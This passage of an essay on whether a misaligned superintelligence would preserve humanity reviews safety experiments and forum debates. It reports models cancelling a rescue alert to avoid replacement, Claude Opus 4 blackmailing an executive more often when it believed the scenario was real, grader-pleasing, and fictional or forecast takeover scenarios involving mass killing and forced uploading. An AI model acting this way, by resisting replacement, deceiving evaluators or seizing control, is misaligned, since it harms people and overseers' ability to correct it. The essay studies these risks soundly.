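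Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. The model with the beneficial training held up better than the other model. They say more work is needed to explain why.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their invented conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

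### When a model has to choose between its goal and a life

Some experiments test concern for people directly. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the harshest scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models tested canceled it. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was extremely contrived.

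*ManagerBench* (2025) uses more ordinary dilemmas. A model acting as a manager must choose between an option that achieves its goal but harms people and a safe option that fails to achieve it. A second set of scenarios puts only objects at risk, to catch models that avoid every option that sounds bad. Many leading models consistently chose to harm people, while others were so cautious that they chose the safe option even when only objects were at risk. The models mostly agreed with humans about which options were harmful, which suggests that they chose those options because they gave the harm too little weight, rather than because they failed to recognize it.

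Other tests make a model choose between its own survival and people's. *PacifAIst* (2025) gave eight models 700 scenarios in which their own interests conflicted with human safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash put people first in about 90% of them, and GPT-5, the lowest scorer, in about 79%. *ConflictBench* (2026) draws the choice out over a longer story. In one story, an AI has agreed to sacrifice itself for a city, then reads that its memories are dissolving and is given a tempting chance to abort. The model in that example kept its commitment, but one run can't show how often models do.

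Models may also value some people much more than others. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also seemed to value its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. Forced choices are a crude way to measure values, and GPT-4o is an old model.

Newer models generally behave better. Jagadeesh and colleagues found steady improvement on their tests from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but recent models were still relatively weak at accepting correction and being open about their reasoning.

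Most of these tests measure something much stronger than slight concern. A manager who harms people to meet a target might still pay a billionth of the company's revenue to avoid harming them. Counting kind choices doesn't help much either, because even zero in 300 trials would only show with 95% confidence that the model makes them less than about 1% of the time. A better test would keep the benefit to a person fixed and gradually reduce what the model gives up until it chose to help. If it still refused when helping meant giving up practically nothing, that would be a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would preserve humanity just because doing so required little.

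### What kind behaviour today can tell us

Today's models are usually kind to the people they talk to, but those people decide whether to keep using them, and developers decide whether to retrain them. If a caring AI and an approval-seeking AI would both act kindly in 99% of tests, you can't tell from a million kind answers which one you have. You can tell only from cases where being kind and winning approval require different actions, as when o3 expected its grader to approve of broken promises.

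Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In another of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 55% of the time when it said it believed the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it said it believed this was a test. Højmark and colleagues found GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between users and graders as a test and siding with the users. An AI that had taken over would no longer have tests to behave well for.

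A superintelligence would also be a different system from any model available now. Apollo Research says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluating current models is now its second priority, because these evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now puts more effort into studying how training produces motives.

Still, kind behaviour is some evidence of concern. Much of it probably comes from imitating human writing, which a model learns before anyone rewards it for pleasing people. If models were callous even when kindness earned them approval, that would be a very bad sign, so their kindness removes one reason for pessimism. A habit can also outlast the reason it formed. Human kindness may have begun among people who could return a favour, but people campaigned to save the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a species of bat, without expecting anything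 in return.

The low-cost argument requires only that a trace of such a habit survive training, so Greenblatt's rough estimate of 50% for an AI that is slightly kind for its own reasons seems defensible. An estimate near zero, like Yudkowsky's, or near 100% would require more knowledge of how training forms motives than anyone has. An estimate near 100% would be especially hard to support if developers keep training AIs mainly on tasks where nobody rewards kindness.

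## If an AI wanted humans to exist, would it preserve the ones there are?

It might not, because an AI could want humans to exist and still alter them, replace them or keep only a record of them. Defenders of the low-cost argument reply that concern for weak creatures naturally includes respect for what those creatures want. That reply is fairly strong, but an AI that respected people's wish to live could still leave them with no power over their future.

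### Wishes, babies and better humans

Soares grants that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thinks most versions of pseudokindness would go wrong.

Soares expects that if the AI gave everyone a small budget of energy and matter and granted any wish within it, only the most careful people would end up alive and well. He points out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Even without a terrible wish, people might approve a series of small changes to themselves and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start.

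Soares also asks what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby. A baby wants milk and warmth and has no wish to grow up, so an AI that satisfied only the preferences it found might keep the baby from ageing. To do better, it would have to consider preferences the baby doesn't have yet. Soares's ideal is what Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work this out, but he doubts that it would care about that rather than about what people say they want or what their behaviour suggests.

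Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples, meant as illustrations rather than predictions, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. One commenter on Soares's exchange with Christiano replied that almost any way of reading human preferences would show that people don't want to die. That seems right, and it rules out many of the deadlier examples for an AI that cares about preferences at all.

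An AI that wanted humans to exist might still replace the ones there are, because it might care about something human-like without caring what people want. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even more horses would have disappeared after 1910 if people had been able to buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. An AI's other preferences could also distort its preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

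Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing creatures would survive long reflection. He compares it to caring about gods. People who stop believing in gods don't feel they have become cruel to them, because caring about gods no longer makes sense to them. Habryka thinks he might come to see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones who could exist instead. Greenblatt finds it implausible that most people would reach this conclusion about humans who want to go on living.

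Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answered that reflection rarely feels horrifying to the one doing it. Some people's reflection leads them to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Habryka finds that path deeply horrifying, but they were content to follow it. An AI could likewise be satisfied that it had stayed kind even if no human would agree.

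### From wolves to dogs

People have already remade an animal they valued. In his lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) describes his two dogs as happy, well fed and free of chores, though their ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. He says domestication began with closeness rather than force, when wolves that lingered near campfires got warmth and scraps (Gresham College, 2026).

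Over at least 14,000 years, people then favoured the animals that suited them. They kept the wolf's loyalty to its pack and its sense of smell, and bred for tameness, herding and eventually flat faces. Vets now deliver most bulldog litters by caesarean because the puppies' heads are too big for their mothers' hips. Meanwhile, people wiped out wolves in Britain and most of the United States. The world now has perhaps 250,000 wolves and at least 700 million dogs. In numbers, the wolf's descendants are a huge success, but some, such as pugs, bear little resemblance to wolves.

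Wolves became dogs through changes between generations, however, so an AI that bred humans in the same way could leave everyone now alive unharmed. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines such a programme starting with genetic changes to prevent disease. It suggests that selective breeding is harder to argue against than it looks if the resulting people suffer less. A superintelligence could instead edit people directly, or start again with new ones.

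The scenario *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has an ending of this last kind. An AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and its robots scan the victims' brains. By 2035 it keeps bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms, read about the AI's research and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the AI's drives. The story is fiction, but an AI that learned to seek approval in training could plausibly prefer creatures that approve more readily than people do. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research expects a similar outcome if an AI takes over with some of its human-related goals intact. The reader predicts that in 99% of such cases, a figure the reader admits to making up, the AI would create crude simulated humans who praise its work around the clock.

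### The aliens who want to keep their planet

Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound much more delicate than it is. He imagines a weak alien species debating what humans will do when they arrive. One alien says humans may leave them a trillionth of the universe, since humans gain nothing from murdering the aliens and seem to care a little about being nice. Another says humans will have strong opinions about how the aliens' society should look and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano finds the second alien's fear far-fetched, since respecting others usually means leaving them alone.

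Leaving people alone would also avoid some of Soares's problems. The AI wouldn't hand out wishes, and babies would grow up with their parents as they do now. But an AI rapidly industrialising the solar system couldn't leave people entirely alone. It would have to protect them from its own industry and stop them from building a rival.

Greenblatt offers a similar test in the comments on his notes. He asks whether humans who found aliens that wanted to keep living on their planet, and didn't want it turned into computronium (matter arranged to do as much computing as possible), would do anything to them that the aliens would consider as bad as being killed. He thinks respect for the wishes of existing intelligent creatures is a reasonably plausible kind of caring, and that an AI might well develop a little of it without serious effort at alignment.

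One reader responded by imagining a planet of conscious aliens who love paperclips. They have many other desires, and their children could grow up to enjoy life in their own alien way. But their conventional morality holds that the best possible future is one where they build a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, including themselves and their children. They would strongly object to being stopped, and they wouldn't accept a large pile of paperclips somewhere else as compensation. The reader predicts that many humans would still demand violent intervention to stop them.

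I suspect most people would at least want to save the children. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, though, because the humans would be intervening to keep the aliens alive. Another reader doubted that such a species could arise naturally. But the example shows that people respect others' preferences only up to a point, and an AI's limits could differ from ours. It might be as horrified by factory farming, or by parents passing on their religion, as we would be by the paperclip-lovers.

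Some readers thought humans would override the wishes of even ordinary aliens. One expected people to forbid the aliens from building a superintelligence, and perhaps to upload them against their will because the same planet could then support far more minds. That would be about how Soares fears an AI would treat us. After his exchange with Christiano, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them.

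### What counts as survival?

People who agree that an AI would "preserve humanity" may have very different futures in mind. Greenblatt's definitions apply to the main possibilities as follows.

| Outcome | What happens to people alive today | Does Greenblatt count it as death? |
|---|---|---|
| Free life on Earth | They keep a livable planet and run their own affairs | No |
| Shelters | They live in sealed habitats while industry ruins the planet | No |
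| Captivity | They stay alive, but the AI controls where and how they live | No |
| Uploading with consent | They agree to continue as computer emulations | No |
| Uploading without consent | The AI scans them without asking | Yes, unless they would be fine with it on reflection |
| Remaking | The AI changes their minds without informed consent | Yes, if they become extremely different people or would think it as bad as death |
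| Stored records | The AI keeps their scans but never runs them | Yes |

Greenblatt's test for survival is mostly what a person would accept after thinking it over, so having a living body isn't enough. He included remaking to cover outcomes such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. Someone who wouldn't have minded being uploaded still counts as dead if they would hate what happens to the upload afterwards. He also says some outcomes could be as bad as death or worse without counting as death, and captivity could easily be one of them.

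Consent is harder to judge when the AI controls the alternatives. One reader imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a modest life in a shelter and a far better life as an upload. Most would choose to be uploaded, which the reader considered ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt agreed that such cases are messy. He said counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates, because keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources. He also thinks a slightly kind AI would avoid uploading people who regard uploading as death if it had a better option.

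Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload of their brain would still be them. He therefore calls it death when an AI destroys someone's body and keeps a backup of their brain, even if somebody runs the backup later. He conceded that saying everyone would die without mentioning this possibility might mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote. Another commenter suspected that many people, especially religious ones, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than an ordinary death.

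### Comfortable and powerless

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov forecasts a comfortable but powerless future for humanity. He argues that a superintelligence would be limited by matter and the speed of light, and hardly at all by skill. Curing diseases and building pleasant places to live mostly take skill, so an AI that kept humanity around would have no reason to make it live in poor conditions. But giving humanity more galaxies would use up matter that the AI wants for itself. Nesov therefore thinks loss of power is the one hardship that even a mildly friendly AI would have a reason to impose.

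In his view, life under such an AI needn't feel oppressive. People obey the laws of physics in every detail without feeling coerced, and a superintelligence could leave their decisions to them in much the same way. But the arrangement would limit how far they could grow. Someone who wanted to become as powerful a mind as the AI would run out of matter, and in the very distant future humanity's small share of resources would be used up.

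One commenter called keeping people alive but powerless a fragile equilibrium, because an AI that valued them slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power. I think the range between those two outcomes is wider. If preserving humanity takes a billionth of the AI's resources and giving people a real share of power takes at least a thousandth, the AI's concern could vary by a factor of a million and still leave people alive and powerless.

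A bigger weakness is Nesov's broad definition of survival. His "future of humanity" includes any minds that develop out of human civilisation, and it may contain few biological humans or none. He accepts that a superintelligence unwilling to give humanity many resources could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs at first playing the part of human society. He says this would preserve the future of humanity, but Greenblatt would probably call it extinction.

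The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that comfort wouldn't make up for the loss of power. He begins with a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. Citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even people it treated kindly would be unfree.

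This is also a good answer to Nesov's comparison with physics, since an AI could change its mind, while the laws of physics stay the same. The exiles at Wybalenna had well-meaning protectors but still depended on decisions they couldn't control. Sparrow's argument applies to friendly AI as much as to misaligned AI, and he concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

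### When a small wish points the wrong way

If a motive that gets only a billionth of an AI's resources is enough to save humanity, an equally weak motive can also be enough to destroy it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes listed other things an AI might slightly want to do with Earth, such as restoring its ecosystems, making it beautiful, maximising obedience to the law or creating rewarding work for a personal assistant. Any of these could be deadly if the AI pursued it without limit.

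An AI could satisfy many such wishes and still let people survive. If it wanted Earth as a nature reserve, it could house people elsewhere using few resources. If it liked obedient humans, it could create new ones and leave existing people alone. It would have to kill or alter existing people only if it wanted something about them in particular, such as their absence or their approval.

Greenblatt considers two ways an AI might come to want this. First, humans feature so heavily in training that an AI could acquire some odd goal about them. He thinks an AI that reflected on such a goal would probably replace it with something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Second, some distant party could offer the AI something in exchange for harming people. He can't see why anyone would care about hurting such a powerless group, except perhaps to carry out a threat against someone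 who cares about them, which could be worse for the victims than death. For these reasons he put the chance of many deaths from such wishes at only 8%.

If reflection tends to remove specific goals about living people, as Greenblatt suggests, it could also remove a slight wish to keep them alive, which is close to what Habryka expects. Greenblatt could answer that respect for existing creatures is a general principle, whereas a wish to rewire eight billion particular people is not. That answer helps only if the AI's concern for people began as a principle.

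Christiano adds that an AI would gain nothing from spite in training. He expects that an AI that learned to make threats would mostly use them to get other things it wanted, without coming to enjoy cruelty. Another commenter replied that spite could develop when AIs train against one another, or when developers try to teach them a sense of justice. The commenter might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than act on whatever mixture of desires it had about humans.

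Christiano's argument makes it look unlikely that an AI would hate humans, but it doesn't apply to an AI wanting people who are easier to please. Training could reward that desire directly, because an AI scores better when the people judging it are more easily satisfied.
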